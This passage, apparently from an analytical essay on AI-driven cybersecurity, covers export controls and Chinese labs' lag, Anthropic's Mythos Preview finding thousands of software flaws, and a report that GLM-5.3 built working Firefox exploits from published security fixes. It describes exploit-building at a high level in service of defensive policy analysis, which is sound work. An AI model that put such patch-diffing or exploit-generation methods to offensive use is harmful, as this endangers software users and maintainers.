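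Distillation makes both kinds of evidence harder to interpret. If Chinese companies kept up mainly by training on American models' answers, a short lag doesn't show that the controls failed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at exploiting flaws than at attacking the simulated network. American models often refuse to write exploits, so a company training on their answers would have few good examples of them.

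Nobody can observe how long the lag would have been without the controls. A six-month lag could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they lengthened it from three months to six. As of October 2026, there is fairly good evidence that the controls haven't kept Chinese companies years behind, but only weak evidence on whether they have delayed them by a few months. A delay of a few months would still matter for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic was trying to gain only about that much time. But the controls had no effect on OpenAI, the first competitor to catch up.

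### What defenders did with the time

By 2 June Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the slow steps were now confirming each flaw, reporting it to the software's maintainers, some of whom are volunteers, and repairing it. A flaw also stays open on each computer until the owner installs the repair.

In Mosca's terms, $y$ is the time defenders need to get the repairs installed by most people, and $z$ is the time until attackers have a model that can find the same flaws. Anthropic thought $y$ could be longer than $z$. It said in April that defending the world's software "might take years", while AI was likely to improve substantially within months. But each repair is useful by itself, so defenders benefit from the time they have even if they don't finish before attackers catch up.

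Repairs also create a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before users receive them in an update. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. That is the whole budget of RAND's weakest attacker class, although such an attacker may lack the skill to set up the work.

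In Fort's test, even the smallest model recognised the FreeBSD flaw once he had shown it the right function. A published fix also shows where a flaw was, so an attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview to exploit flaws that Mythos Preview found, if the fixes become public before they reach users. To get the full benefit of the delay before competitors catch up, software makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on users' computers.

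On 6 October, six months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with a programme open to security professionals who qualify, with three levels of access. The programme includes a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic moved Project Glasswing's members to a level called Specialized Access.
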